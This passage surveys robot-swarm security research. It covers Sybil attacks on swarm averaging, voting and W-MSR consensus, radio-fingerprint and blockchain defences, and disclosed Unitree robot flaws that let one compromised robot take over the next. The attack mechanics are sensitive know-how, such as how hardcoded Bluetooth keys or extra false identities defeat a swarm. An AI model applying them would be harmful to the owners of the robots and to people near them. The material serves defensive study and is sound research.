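The other method, an adaptation of k-means, gives each group a central robot called a root. The remaining robots form a tree beneath the nearest root, and each reports how many robots are below it. The root passes its role to the neighbour that reports the largest number, so the role moves towards the middle of the group. If a malicious robot reports a falsely large number, the role moves one step closer to it each round until that robot becomes the root.

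Gandhe and Otte scored the groups with the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well separated they are. For robot $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to robots in its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to robots outside the group. Its score is

$$c_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A robot that is on average 10 centimetres from its own group and 40 centimetres from the others scores 0.75. If the whole swarm ends up in a single group, the score is zero. The table gives the average results as percentages of the score for the true grouping. The researchers knew the true grouping because they had generated the layouts.

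| Method and setting | No attack | Attack | Attack with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN, simulated | 97% | 66% | 95% |
| DBSCAN, real robots | 98% | 72% | 99% |
| k-means, simulated | 85% | 8% | 74% |
| k-means, real robots | 94% | 40% | 71% |

Accuracy fell much more with k-means. A single malicious robot could take over the roots of all three groups, so adding a second or third made little difference, whereas with DBSCAN each additional one reduced accuracy further. Gandhe and Otte conclude that a swarm becomes more vulnerable as it becomes more centralised. This is plausible, but they used a different attack on each method, which may explain some of the difference.

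The last column shows what happened when the robots tried to detect and ignore the malicious members. In the DBSCAN version, a robot began ignoring any neighbour that kept repeating one number without moving towards the group's value. In the k-means version, robots had to report the identities of the robots below them as well as the total. If two branches listed the same robot, the swarm added the robots that made the conflicting reports to a list of suspects. Listing identities makes a false total harder to sustain, but the messages grow with the swarm, which burdens small robots with slow links.

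Detection restored nearly all the lost accuracy in DBSCAN but only part of it in k-means, where the malicious robot did damage before the others could isolate it. The test was also easy for both detectors, because Gandhe and Otte designed them for the particular attacks it used. They acknowledge that other attacks, such as a robot sending random numbers, would require a more sophisticated detector.

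### Spread from one robot to the next

The attacks so far require someone to open a robot, capture one or join its network. Flaws in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree raised the possibility that a compromised robot could take over others by itself.

Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one such flaw on 20 September 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), an owner's phone connects a new Unitree robot to Wi-Fi over Bluetooth. The phone finds the robot, passes a check and can then change its network settings. The robots encrypted this exchange, but the keys were written into the software, and Makris had published them in July. To pass the check, a device only had to encrypt one fixed word with those keys. An error in how the robot handled Wi-Fi settings then let an intruder run commands with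 full control of the machine.

NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 and humanoid G1 and H1, which share firmware. Makris and Finisterre argued that the attack could spread without human help because an infected robot could contact any of these models within Bluetooth range. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so the spread was a prediction. Unitree had stopped answering the researchers in July, but on 29 September it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

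In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed a new route into the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. This time the attacker needed a key specific to that robot. The robot sent the key in encrypted form to any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing, and only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt it. But the service decrypted it for anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether the robot belonged to that account, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

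With the decrypted key, an attacker could pass the robot's own check and reach the Wi-Fi settings, where a memory error gave full control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the record of the flaw from the Spanish agency INCIBE, covers firmware up to version 1.5.2 and classes the problem as missing authentication. That describes the robot's first response over Bluetooth, but the cloud mistake was in authorisation, as in the Shark case.

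Laflamme also succeeded in passing the attack from one G1 to another. He used only two robots, in the same room, so the test confirms that one robot can compromise the next but does not show whether the attack could continue to a third, or how fast it would spread through a building. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) suggests that a warehouse or campus with dozens of G1s close together would be at particular risk. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

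Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before Laflamme published. This broke the attack chain he had tested, since the key for each new robot had to come from the cloud. The 2025 flaw could not be fixed centrally, because its keys were already in the robots and each machine needed new software.

The cloud fix does not remove the flaws in the robot's firmware. An attacker can still exploit them with an account linked to the target robot or with a key obtained earlier. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm any firmware version that fixed the flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. has since reported that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it should block the attack, although Laflamme has not tested it. A G1 EDU running version 1.5.2 remains exposed to anyone who obtained its key before the July change and can get within Bluetooth range.

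## One robot with many identities: false votes in a swarm

In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as several robots. An attack that spreads from one humanoid to the next gains the attacker one robot at a time, but in a swarm that counts messages, an attacker may not need more robots. The stranger on the hillside could use one radio to transmit as drone 7, then as drones 13, 14 and 15, and the eleven real drones would add four entries to their tables of neighbours.

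### The effect on an average, a vote and a search

Suppose ten robots are driving together at a heading of 0 degrees, and each averages its own heading with all the headings it receives. An attacker in range of all ten reports 90 degrees under $k$ identities. After one round, the mean is

$$\frac{10 \times 0 + k \times 90}{10 + k}$$

One identity moves the swarm to 8.2 degrees, and ten move it to 45.

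Under plain averaging, one persistent liar eventually turns the whole swarm, so extra identities mainly speed up the attack. With one identity, the gap between the swarm's heading and 90 degrees shrinks by an eleventh each round, and the robots take 48 rounds to come within a degree of that heading. With ten identities, the gap halves each round and the robots take only seven rounds, which leaves an operator much less time to notice.

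An attacker can reverse a swarm's vote once it has enough false identities. Suppose ten honest robots must choose between a northern and a southern site, and seven prefer the north. One false vote for the south doesn't change the result, but five produce a southern majority of eight to seven. If all ten honest robots prefer the north, the attacker needs eleven false identities. If the swarm accepts any new ID number as a new robot, creating eleven is hardly more difficult than creating five.

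False members can also do harm by staying silent. If a decision needs the support of more than half the members, a swarm of ten honest robots and ten silent false identities never decides, because the honest robots make up only half of it. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) included abstention among four attacks on a group of real robots that vote on which coloured landmarks are valuable. In a combined attack, the hostile robots voted falsely on the green and blue landmarks and abstained on the red ones.

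When drones divide up an area, extra identities make a lie harder to spot. Take the 900-metre strip again, with three real drones that each move to the middle of their own stretch. An attacker who wants the right-hand 600 metres unwatched can add one false drone that enters from that end and stops at 350 metres. The real drones then move to 50, 150 and 250 metres. But the false drone can be spotted, because its stretch runs from 300 to 900 metres and a real drone would fly towards the middle of it, at 600. With six false drones, at 350, 450 and so on up to 850 metres, the same 600 metres go unwatched, but every reported position is in the middle of its own 100-metre stretch, as the rule requires.

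### What Douceur proved

The obvious remedy is to ensure that each identity belongs to a different robot. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur studied this problem in peer-to-peer systems, where many computers store files or share work without a central server and know one another only through messages. He showed that without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a Sybil attack is always possible, except under conditions that a large system cannot realistically meet.

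His model favours the defenders by assuming that every message reaches every participant within a set time, nobody can jam the network, and everyone can use public-key cryptography. A participant's identity can be a code computed from its public key, which nobody else can forge. However, one machine can generate any number of key pairs and sign valid messages with each. Signatures let a robot recognise a sender it has met before, but messages signed with different keys may still come from one machine.

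Douceur argues that, without an authority, two participants can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one alone could not. For example, a robot could give every newcomer a computing puzzle with a time limit or ask it to store a large amount of random data. He shows that an attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can pass as $\rho$ participants. If a swarm sets puzzles easy enough for a small drone's processor, a laptop with twenty times that processor's power could therefore pass as twenty drones.

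The second result is that the robot must test all identities at once. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same processor and build up any number of identities. Storage tests can avoid this problem because the robot can keep asking for pieces of the stored data, but they fill most of each participant's memory for as long as they last.

Members could instead vouch for newcomers. Suppose a robot accepts any identity that three members support. Three colluding members can then create as many identities as they like, and so can one machine with the resources of four ordinary ones. Even the weakest attacker can gain extra identities if honest robots test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest robots, it can appear to each group of three under a different name. Each group vouches for the name it tested, so the attacker ends up with four accepted identities.

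To prevent all this, the participants would need nearly equal resources, and every participant would have to test all identities at the same time. The number of participants required to vouch for a new identity would also have to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Twelve identical drones come closer to these conditions than the internet does, but an attacker could use a more powerful processor, and a drone on battery power has little energy to spare for solving puzzles.

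A central authority can stop one robot from voting under many identities by giving each robot exactly one. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring this, and that in practice someone has to check by hand or in person. The authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities. An owner who loads the keys into twelve drones before a flight can manage this, and an attacker then has to capture a drone or steal its key for every extra vote. Checking and revoking identities is much harder in an open swarm.

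Douceur's result also assumes that participants have no direct physical knowledge of one another. Robots have bodies, and a transmitter can be in only one place at a time, so a swarm can use physical evidence to check identities even without an authority.

### Discarding the extreme values

Many designs for robot teams accept that a few members may lie and try to limit the damage. A common method is weighted mean-subsequence-reduced consensus, or W-MSR. The designer first chooses a number $F$, the largest number of malicious robots the network should withstand. As Renganathan and Summers, in *Spoof Resilient Coordination for Distributed Multi-Robot Systems* (2017), describe it, each honest robot then does the following in every round:

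1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the $F$ largest values among those above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages what is left, including its own value.

Suppose $F = 1$ and a robot's own value is 0. Its honest neighbours send 0, 1 and 2, and a malicious one sends 90. The robot discards the 90, has no values below 0 to discard, and moves to $(0 + 0 + 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75$. Plain averaging would have moved it to 18.6.

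The method works without identifying the liar. With one liar and $F = 1$, a false value above the robot's own survives only if the robot has discarded a value at least as high, which must have come from an honest neighbour. Any false value that survives therefore falls within the range of honest values. However, the robot also discards good data. Without the malicious neighbour, for example, the robot would discard the honest value 2 and move to 0.33 instead of 0.75. W-MSR guarantees only that the honest robots agree on some value between their lowest and highest starting values, which need not be their true average.

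Even this guarantee requires enough links between the robots. In a swarm made up of two groups of four, each robot might receive values from the other three members of its own group and one member of the other group. The first group starts at 0 and the second at 10. With $F = 1$, each robot in the first group discards the single 10 it receives, and each robot in the second discards the single 0. The groups never agree, even though every robot reports its true value.

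Graph robustness is a measure of whether a network has enough links to prevent this. Take any two groups of robots, $S_1$ and $S_2$, with no members in common. Let $X_1$ be the members of $S_1$ that have at least $r$ neighbours outside $S_1$, and define $X_2$ in the same way for $S_2$. The network is $(r,s)$-robust if every such pair of groups satisfies at least one of these conditions:

$$|X_1| = |S_1|, \qquad |X_2| = |S_2|, \qquad |X_1| + |X_2| \ge s$$

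W-MSR works against up to $F$ malicious robots exactly when the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. For $F = 1$, the network must be $(2, 2)$-robust. The two groups of four fail the test because none of their members has two neighbours in the other group.

### How one extra identity defeats the method

The designer chooses $F$ based on how many robots an attacker might control, but each robot applies it to the identities it hears. In the example with $F = 1$, suppose the malicious neighbour sends 90 under two names. The robot discards one 90 and keeps the other, so it moves to $(0 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 90)/5 = 18.6$. The remaining 90 does as much damage as a single liar would with no filter.

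Renganathan, Fathian and colleagues (2021) proved a theorem about this weakness in *Spoof Resilient Coordination in Distributed and Robust Robotic Networks*. If any network is just robust enough for W-MSR, meaning that it is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust but not $(F+2, F+2)$-robust, there is at least one position from which a malicious robot can defeat the method by adding $F$ false identities.

The proof starts from two groups that fail the stricter test. The honest robots in the first group have the lowest honest starting values, and a malicious robot in that group reports an even lower value. The malicious robot and its $F$ copies send $F + 1$ identical false values. The honest robots that receive them discard only $F$ each round, so at least one always enters the average. This pulls those robots below the range that W-MSR is supposed to protect, and the rest follow until the whole network settles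 on the attacker's value.

Under the theorem, some positions in the network may still be more dangerous than others. In some networks, fewer than $F$ identities, even one, can be enough. A designer could add links and choose a larger $F$, but the robots would then discard more honest data, and the attacker could add more identities in response.

Both papers simulated a network of six honest robots and one malicious one, designed for $F = 1$. In the earlier simulation, the malicious robot kept reporting the value 300. W-MSR kept the honest robots' values within their original range until the malicious robot added one false identity, and then all six converged on 300. In the later simulation, the robots were forming a hexagon, and one false identity drew the formation out of its safe area.

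### Looking for two names with one transmitter

The proposed defence relies on the fact that all the false identities share one transmitter. Each robot records a fingerprint of every neighbour's radio signal, a set of numbers such as its direction and arrival time. It then compares the fingerprints in pairs. If $d_{jk}$ is the distance between the fingerprints of neighbours $j$ and $k$, their similarity is

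$$\gamma_{jk} = \frac{1}{1 + d_{jk}}$$

and the robot's confidence in neighbour $j$ is the product of $1 - \gamma_{jk}$ over all the other neighbours. Two names with identical fingerprints have a similarity of 1, so both get a confidence of 0. The robot then ignores the false identity and the malicious robot behind it, and applies W-MSR to the remaining neighbours. With perfect measurements, Renganathan and colleagues prove that this works against any number of false identities. The number of physical malicious robots must still not exceed $F$, and the network must still be $(F+1, F+1)$-robust.

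Real signals are noisy, so the robot needs a confidence threshold below which it rejects a neighbour. The right threshold depends on the number of neighbours. If every pair of fingerprints is 4 units apart, an honest robot has a confidence of 0.8 when there is one other neighbour to compare it with, but only 0.13 when there are nine. Two honest robots close together can also look like one robot with two names. Renganathan and colleagues calculate the worst-case probability of such mistakes from the mean and spread of the fingerprints, without assuming the shape of their distribution. The risk falls as the robots move further apart.

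According to *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019), a Sybil attacker may try to fool other robots by changing its transmission power so that its false identities' signals differ. Signal strength alone would therefore make a poor fingerprint.

Renganathan and Summers found that the longer the robots took to detect the false identity, the further the attacker moved their final value. They also showed that robots can repair the damage after a late detection if they keep a record of the signals they have received.

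Renganathan and colleagues tested the method on seven Spheros, small rolling robots that communicate by Bluetooth. Six were honest and had to form a hexagon, while a person steered the malicious one from a phone. Its false identity reported a position offset by 50 centimetres in each dimension. The method detected and isolated the attack. A webcam above the robots tracked their positions, and one computer calculated the movements of all six honest robots, using for each only the data that robot would have received over its links. The experiment shows that the update rule can steer real machines, but it gives little evidence that small robots could measure the fingerprints and exclude an impostor by themselves.

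### Making influence costly

Another approach is to charge for each vote. Several research groups have done this with a blockchain, a ledger that every robot keeps a copy of. The robots add records in blocks, and altering an old block invalidates all the later ones. A program on the ledger, called a smart contract, combines the robots' estimates. *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) compared this approach with classical consensus methods in simulation. According to a later paper by the same group, the comparison showed that a classical method designed to withstand malicious robots could not resist Sybil attacks.

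In that later paper, *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested the idea on up to 24 Pi-pucks, small wheeled robots with a cheap onboard computer. Their task was the floor-tile estimate described earlier, again with 25 per cent white. To submit an estimate, a robot staked 40 digital tokens. The contract rejected estimates too far from the swarm's current one and averaged the rest. Robots with accepted estimates got their stakes back, plus an equal share of the rejected robots' stakes. If the contract rejected three estimates out of 16, the other 13 robots split 120 tokens, gaining about 9.2 each.

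Every robot also received a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This let all of them take part at first. The payments soon became rare, however, and robots that kept sending bad estimates ran out of tokens. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0 per cent, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. Plain averaging would have given about 15.6 per cent, an error of 9.4 points. The researchers ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation.

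The method can disadvantage honest robots too. In one long simulation, two of them sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and earned noticeably less than the other honest robots afterwards. The ledger is slow, with at least 15 seconds between blocks, so Strobel and colleagues suggest handling time-critical data locally.

The method also depends heavily on the first estimate. The 2023 paper gives the cut-off for rejection as 20 percentage points, while Zakir and colleagues, who include all three of its authors, give it as 10. The smaller figure fits the results better. With nine liars, the first average is about 15.6, so an honest report of 25 is just inside a 10-point limit and a false report of 0 is outside it. A tenth liar would lower the average to 14.6, putting the honest reports outside the limit too.

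These experiments did not test a Sybil attack. The swarm had a fixed list of members, and its ledger is trustworthy only if most of them are honest. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that one robot could control several identities if robots were free to join. The basic income would make this problem worse if the contract paid newcomers on the same terms, because the first two payments total 40 tokens, enough for each false identity to submit one estimate. An open swarm would therefore have to make joining costly, as well as voting.

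Attackers can also earn their tokens honestly and misuse them later. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) studied robots that jointly train a model by exchanging their versions of it, and that again needed tokens to take part. Some malicious robots sent good models at first to build up a balance. Groups of three or more consistently gained more tokens than the honest group. The researchers saw no visible harm to the shared model at that stage, but malicious robots that held most of the tokens could then have manipulated it together.

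In November 2026, Zakir and colleagues tested the 2023 token method in open swarms and found two ways to defeat it. In one, half of the original swarm reported 0 and only honest robots joined later. By then the estimate was so low that the contract rejected the newcomers' correct values as outliers. In the other, malicious robots exploited the public cut-off for outliers. They lowered the average by repeatedly reporting values 9 points below it, just within the cut-off.

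Their replacement lets the swarm vote members out. Each voting robot uses its own private test to list suspects, and the contract removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer cannot vote until it has contributed a set number ($\alpha$) of valid estimates. The researchers also tied new admissions to removals, which they say prevents Sybil attacks by limiting how fast robots can enter.

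The hardest test began with twelve honest robots. Two malicious robots joined after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, and two more joined each time the swarm removed a robot. With $\alpha = 10$, the malicious share rose as high as 80 per cent, but it fell below a third in the last 15 minutes, when the researchers admitted no more attackers. With $\alpha = 1$, newcomers gained votes almost immediately and helped expel honest robots. The ledger could then stall because too few members were left to add blocks, and the swarm could not remove any more robots. The researchers ran each setting ten times in simulation and once with eight real robots, and the real robots showed a similar pattern.

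A waiting period gives honest robots time to act, but it does not prove that each newcomer is a separate physical robot. In these tests, every malicious newcomer was. A single robot with many identities could send ten plausible estimates under each one and then start voting. The detector in the experiments flags three or more robots that send nearly identical estimates, which would catch a careless attacker. Adding a little random noise makes the copies harder to detect. The detector also flagged honest robots as their estimates converged.

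Some ways of pricing votes reward false identities. Zakir and colleagues discuss quadratic voting, in which the total price rises with the square of the number of votes, as a way to stop robots with many tokens from dominating. A robot with 100 tokens can buy ten votes under one identity, but 100 votes if it spreads the tokens over 100 identities.

### Discarding by type

A third response makes the number of copies irrelevant. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust in Resilient Distributed State Estimation* (Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that machines with different hardware and software have different weaknesses. An attacker who learns to break into one type may take over every machine of that type while the others remain safe. The paper is about sensors that work together to track a changing system when each sees only part of it, but the idea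 came from earlier work on consensus.

A robot using this method needs neighbours of at least three types, say red, blue and white. It sorts their estimates and discards them from the highest down until it reaches one from a different type than the highest. It then does the same from the lowest up and averages the rest. Suppose the honest neighbours are a red robot with the value 0, a blue one with 1 and a white one with 2, and the attacker sends 90 under ten red identities. The robot discards all ten from the top and stops at the white 2, then discards the red 0 from the bottom and stops at the blue 1. The average is 1.5, and it would still be 1.5 if the attacker sent 90 under a thousand red identities.

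This works because only one type is hostile. If the highest value is false, the first value of another type must be honest. The same holds for the lowest value, so the values the robot keeps lie between honest ones. Two types would not be enough, because the robot could discard every value if the red ones were highest and the blue ones lowest.

Mitra and colleagues claim their method has an advantage over radio fingerprints, which always carry some probability of error. They argue that copies of an existing robot have the same digital signature as the original and so belong to the same type. Their guarantee then holds however many copies an attacker makes. They prove this mathematically but do not test it on robots.

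The argument assumes that each robot knows the true type of every neighbour, including the malicious ones. If a red attacker could announce itself as blue, the method would fail, so something such as a certificate has to tie each machine to its type. The attacker must also be confined to one type. An attacker who controls a red robot and copies a blue one's credentials has two hostile types, and the swarm would need a greater variety of robots to cope.

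Using different kinds of robot is expensive because the owner has to build or buy at least three and maintain software for each. The robots also have to be in the right places. Mitra and colleagues show that deciding whether three types can be arranged to make a given network robust enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. They assume a fixed network. But drones on a hillside gain and lose neighbours as they fly, so an arrangement with three types in range of every drone may last only a few minutes.

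## Recognising a false robot by its signal and movements

Most swarm robots carry small, cheap radios that make it hard to measure radio fingerprints, but the effort is worthwhile when credentials are missing or stolen. If the stranger on the hillside transmits as drones 13, 14 and 15 from one antenna, all the messages reach drone 4 along the same paths, perhaps one straight across the gully and another reflected off a rock face. Messages from three real drones would normally arrive from three directions.

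### Measuring where a signal comes from

*Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of this kind built with ordinary Wi-Fi hardware. The network has "servers", drones that provide a service such as delivering parcels, and "clients", robots that broadcast their positions to receive it. The attacker is a single-antenna client that invents other clients. It can move and change its transmission power with every packet. The method assumes that all the servers are honest.

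A server has to measure how much of a client's signal arrives from each direction. This normally takes a large antenna array, which a small drone cannot carry. Gil and colleagues adapted synthetic aperture radar, an imaging technique in which one moving antenna replaces many fixed ones. The drone spins on the spot while it receives packets, so its two antennas, 20 centimetres apart, pass through many positions. Software then processes the readings as if an array had taken them, producing a profile with a peak for each path the signal took. A client behind an obstacle might produce one peak at 40 degrees for the weakened direct signal and another at 60 degrees for a reflection off a wall. The drone can profile every client in range in one spin.

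An attacker cannot alter its profile by changing its transmission power, because the server uses the ratio between the signals at its two antennas. Doubling the power doubles both signals, so the ratio stays the same. The attacker also cannot choose its reflections, which depend on the walls and objects around it.

### From profiles to a confidence weight

The server gives each client $i$ a weight between 0 and 1:

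$$\alpha_i = \beta_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - \gamma_{ij})$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the similarity between the profiles of clients $i$ and $j$, and the product is the one Renganathan and colleagues use. The new factor, $\beta_i$, measures honesty by how well the signal's direction fits the client's reported position. A client that lies about its direction gets a weight close to 0 even if its profile is unique.

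Noise shifts the peaks slightly, so the server has to tolerate small differences. Gil and colleagues estimated the typical shift in their tests at 0.7 degrees. At that noise level, their formula counts two peaks as identical if they are less than about 2.8 degrees apart. At 4 degrees apart, the similarity is about 0.02.

They also derived limits on the average weights. Suppose $m$ servers each receive a client's signal along $k$ paths, and an attacker invents $s$ clients at random positions. The expected weight of a false client is then at most

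$$E[\alpha_{\text{spoof}}] \le \left(\kappa\sqrt{\hat\sigma_\theta\hat\sigma_\phi}\right)^m \left(2mk\,\sigma_\theta\sigma_\phi\right)^s$$

and the expected weight of an honest client, in a network of $c$ clients, is at least

$$E[\alpha_{\text{legit}}] \ge 1 - c\,m\,\hat\sigma_\theta\hat\sigma_\phi\left(\kappa\sqrt{2\sigma_\theta\sigma_\phi}\right)^{mk}$$

$\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_\phi$ are the errors in the vertical and horizontal angles, in radians. $\hat{\sigma}_\theta$ and $\hat{\sigma}_\phi$ also include the error in reported positions, and $\kappa$ is a constant of about 1.03. In the tests, $\hat{\sigma}_\theta$ and $\hat{\sigma}_\phi$ were about 2.7 degrees, or 0.047 radians. With these values, the first bracket of the upper limit, which comes from the honesty check, is about 0.05 with one server and 0.002 with two.

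The other parts of these limits are less certain. The true limits are probably looser, because the published proof sketch multiplies the errors in the two angles, although the chance that at least one of two unlikely errors occurs is close to the sum of their probabilities. The limits also assume random positions, which favours the defender. An attacker could place all its false clients on the line between itself and a server, and they would pass that server's honesty check. The server would then have to rely on their similar profiles, or on a second server positioned to the side of the line.

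The weights can go straight into the calculation that positions the servers. In the coverage task, each client adds a peak $\rho_i(q)$ to a map of how important each place $q$ is, and the servers move to be close to the peaks. Gil and colleagues multiply each peak by its client's weight:

$$\rho(q) = \alpha_1\rho_1(q) + \dots + \alpha_c\rho_c(q)$$

Suppose two honest clients are at one end of a 10-metre corridor and six false ones are at the other. A single server that moves to the average position stops 7.5 metres from the honest clients. If each honest client has a weight of 1 and each false one 0.01, it stops 0.3 metres from them. No one has to decide whether a particular client is false, and a small error in a weight causes only a small error in position.

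### How well the weights worked

Gil and colleagues tested the method with two small quadrotors as servers and ten wheeled iRobot Create robots as clients. The main tests were in a 10 by 8 metre room, where a motion-capture system helped the quadrotors navigate. In the detection test, one quadrotor measured either ten honest clients, or nine honest clients plus an attacker with two to nine additional identities. It classed any client with a weight below 0.5 as false.

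The drone caught 96.3 per cent of false clients, whether the attacker stood still or moved, and all of them when the attacker varied its transmission power. It wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest clients, or 6.1 per cent when the attacker was moving. When the attacker varied its power, a simpler method that compared signal strengths caught only 74.1 per cent of false clients and wrongly flagged 27.3 per cent of honest ones.

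In the coverage test, two drones served three clients over 12 runs with different layouts. Without protection, the largest distance between a drone and its proper position averaged 3.77 metres. With the weights, the drones were off by an average of 2 or 3 centimetres (the paper gives both figures), even when more than 75 per cent of the clients were false.

Errors matter more in deliveries, because a drone either visits a client or does not. Over ten layouts, a drone that visited every reported client flew an average of 41.78 metres. A drone using the method flew 12.05 metres, and one that knew which clients were real flew 10.91.

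A test in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections, showed how the method can harm honest robots. When an honest client stood in line with the attacker, as seen from the server, their signal profiles were nearly identical and the honest client's weight fell well below 1. Moving the two 3 degrees apart was enough to distinguish their profiles. In the ordinary room, reflections from walls and furniture made the profiles distinguishable even when the two were in line. An open hillside has fewer reflections, so conditions there would be closer to those in the chamber, but Gil and colleagues did not test the method outdoors.

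### Tags that create their own reflections

Spinning interrupts a robot's work, and many small robots have only one antenna. *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* presents ScatterID, which avoids both problems. The robot carries four tags, which are lightweight, battery-free circuits that can switch between absorbing and reflecting radio signals. When a neighbour transmits, the tags reflect its signal in turn. The robot measures the signal with and without each tag's reflection, and the difference is that tag's contribution. The tags sit at different points around the antenna, so the four contributions depend on where the neighbour is.

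An attacker that doubles its power might change the contributions from 4, 2, 2 and 1 to 8, 4, 4 and 2, but ScatterID compares only their proportions, which stay the same. Because robots move, it collects ten sets of readings, 0.6 seconds apart, and compares the sequences. These are nearly the same for two names on one moving robot but differ for two robots on different routes.

The researchers tested ScatterID in an office and on a rooftop, with robots moving at 20 centimetres a second. It caught 97.6 per cent of false robots, wrongly rejected 5.1 per cent of honest ones and classified 96.4 per cent of all robots correctly. Its AUROC was 0.988, which means it had a 98.8 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen false robot a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy was almost the same in the office as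 on the rooftop, where there were few natural reflections.

ScatterID depends on robots taking different routes, so two honest robots travelling side by side could look like one robot with two names. This would be a problem for a swarm that flies in formation. The tags are modest hardware, but each test robot also carried a programmable laboratory radio.

Two attackers can defeat this version by sharing their false names. If they swap names between transmissions, name 13 comes from one robot now and from the other a moment later, so its sequence matches no other name's for long. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) revised ScatterID to handle this in *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters*. When two attackers use four names, at least two of the names must share a transmitter at any moment. For each transmission, the revised system therefore records the smallest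 difference between each name's readings and those of any other name. A false name has a close match nearly every time, even though the matching name keeps changing.

In tests with two attackers and two honest robots, the revised system detected over 95 per cent of false names when the attackers colluded, 53.7 percentage points more than the original, even though its training data contained no examples of collusion. Against ordinary attacks, its detection rate was 1.3 points lower than the original's and its false alarm rate was 0.6 points higher. False alarms may rise further in a larger swarm, because an honest robot with fifty neighbours instead of three is more likely to have at least one whose readings happen to resemble its own.

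### Recognising the hardware

These methods look for several identities in one place, so they cannot detect an impostor that uses a single stolen certificate and reports its position truthfully. SecureLink, a 2025 method from Huang and colleagues, instead tries to recognise the individual drone. Tiny manufacturing flaws distort the phase of a drone's Wi-Fi signal and the readings of its accelerometer, barometer and distance sensor. The ground station already receives the signal and the readings in the drone's normal data traffic. A neural network combines them into one fingerprint, which the station compares with earlier recordings of the drone that the newcomer claims to be.

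The combination matters because each kind of flaw is hard to pick out while a drone is flying. With six frames of data, collected in about 0.6 seconds, an earlier method based on phase errors identified 56.7 per cent of samples correctly, compared with 68.8 per cent for one based on accelerometer errors and 98.6 per cent for SecureLink.

Those figures come from tests in which the system had recordings of every drone. Huang and colleagues also tested it against drones it had no recordings of. The test fleet had 20 small DJI Tellos and two larger DJI drones fitted with extra boards that had their own radios and sensors. In each of six rounds, two of the 22 drones posed as registered ones. On average, SecureLink classified 97.5 per cent of samples correctly and rejected 97 per cent of those from impostors. If each attempt were independent, an impostor would have an even chance of being accepted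 within about 23 attempts, so the station should limit retries.

Range also limits the method. Precision, the share of accepted samples that really came from the claimed drone, stayed above 93 per cent up to 30 metres but dropped significantly beyond that. Doubling the number of frames extended the useful range to about 40 metres. The station also needs recordings of each drone in advance, so it cannot verify a drone that newly joins an open swarm.

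The impostors in these tests sent their own sensor readings. A better-prepared attacker could record the real drone's readings and send those instead, since they are only numbers in a message. The station would then have to rely on the radio flaws, which are much weaker evidence by themselves.

| System | Equipment for the check | Attacker assumed | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gil and colleagues | Spinning drone with two antennas and a Wi-Fi card | One transmitter with many names; may move and change power | Room of 10 by 8 m | At least 96% of false clients caught; 3–6% false alarms |
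| ScatterID, original | One antenna and four passive tags | One transmitter with many names; may move and change power | Office and rooftop | 97.6% caught; 5.1% false alarms; accuracy 96.4%; AUROC 0.988 |
| ScatterID, revised | One antenna and four passive tags | As above, or two attackers that swap names | Office and rooftop | 96.1% caught; 5.7% false alarms; accuracy 95.4%; AUROC 0.987 |
| SecureLink | Ground computer with a Wi-Fi card and recordings of each drone | One drone with a stolen certificate | Office, corridor, rooftop and playground | Accuracy 97.5% with unknown impostors |

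### Adding up evidence and asking the neighbours

At a false-alarm rate of 5.1 per cent, a swarm that checks eleven honest drones once each has a 44 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting at least one, if the errors are independent. Because a swarm makes many checks, expelling members after a single alarm would soon leave few robots, so they should collect more evidence before they act.

Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil (2020), in *Crowd Vetting*, do this by giving every message a score between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means that the signal appears to come from a robot with only one name. Each robot adds up a neighbour's scores over $r$ rounds of messages and provisionally trusts that neighbour if the total is at least $r/2$. Suppose the scores of real robots average at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ and those of false ones at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$. The chance of misjudging a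 particular neighbour is then at most

$$e^{-2\varepsilon^2 r}$$

A robot needs 21 rounds to bring this below 1 per cent when signals are fairly clear ($\varepsilon = 1/3$), and about 230 when they are poor ($\varepsilon = 0.1$).

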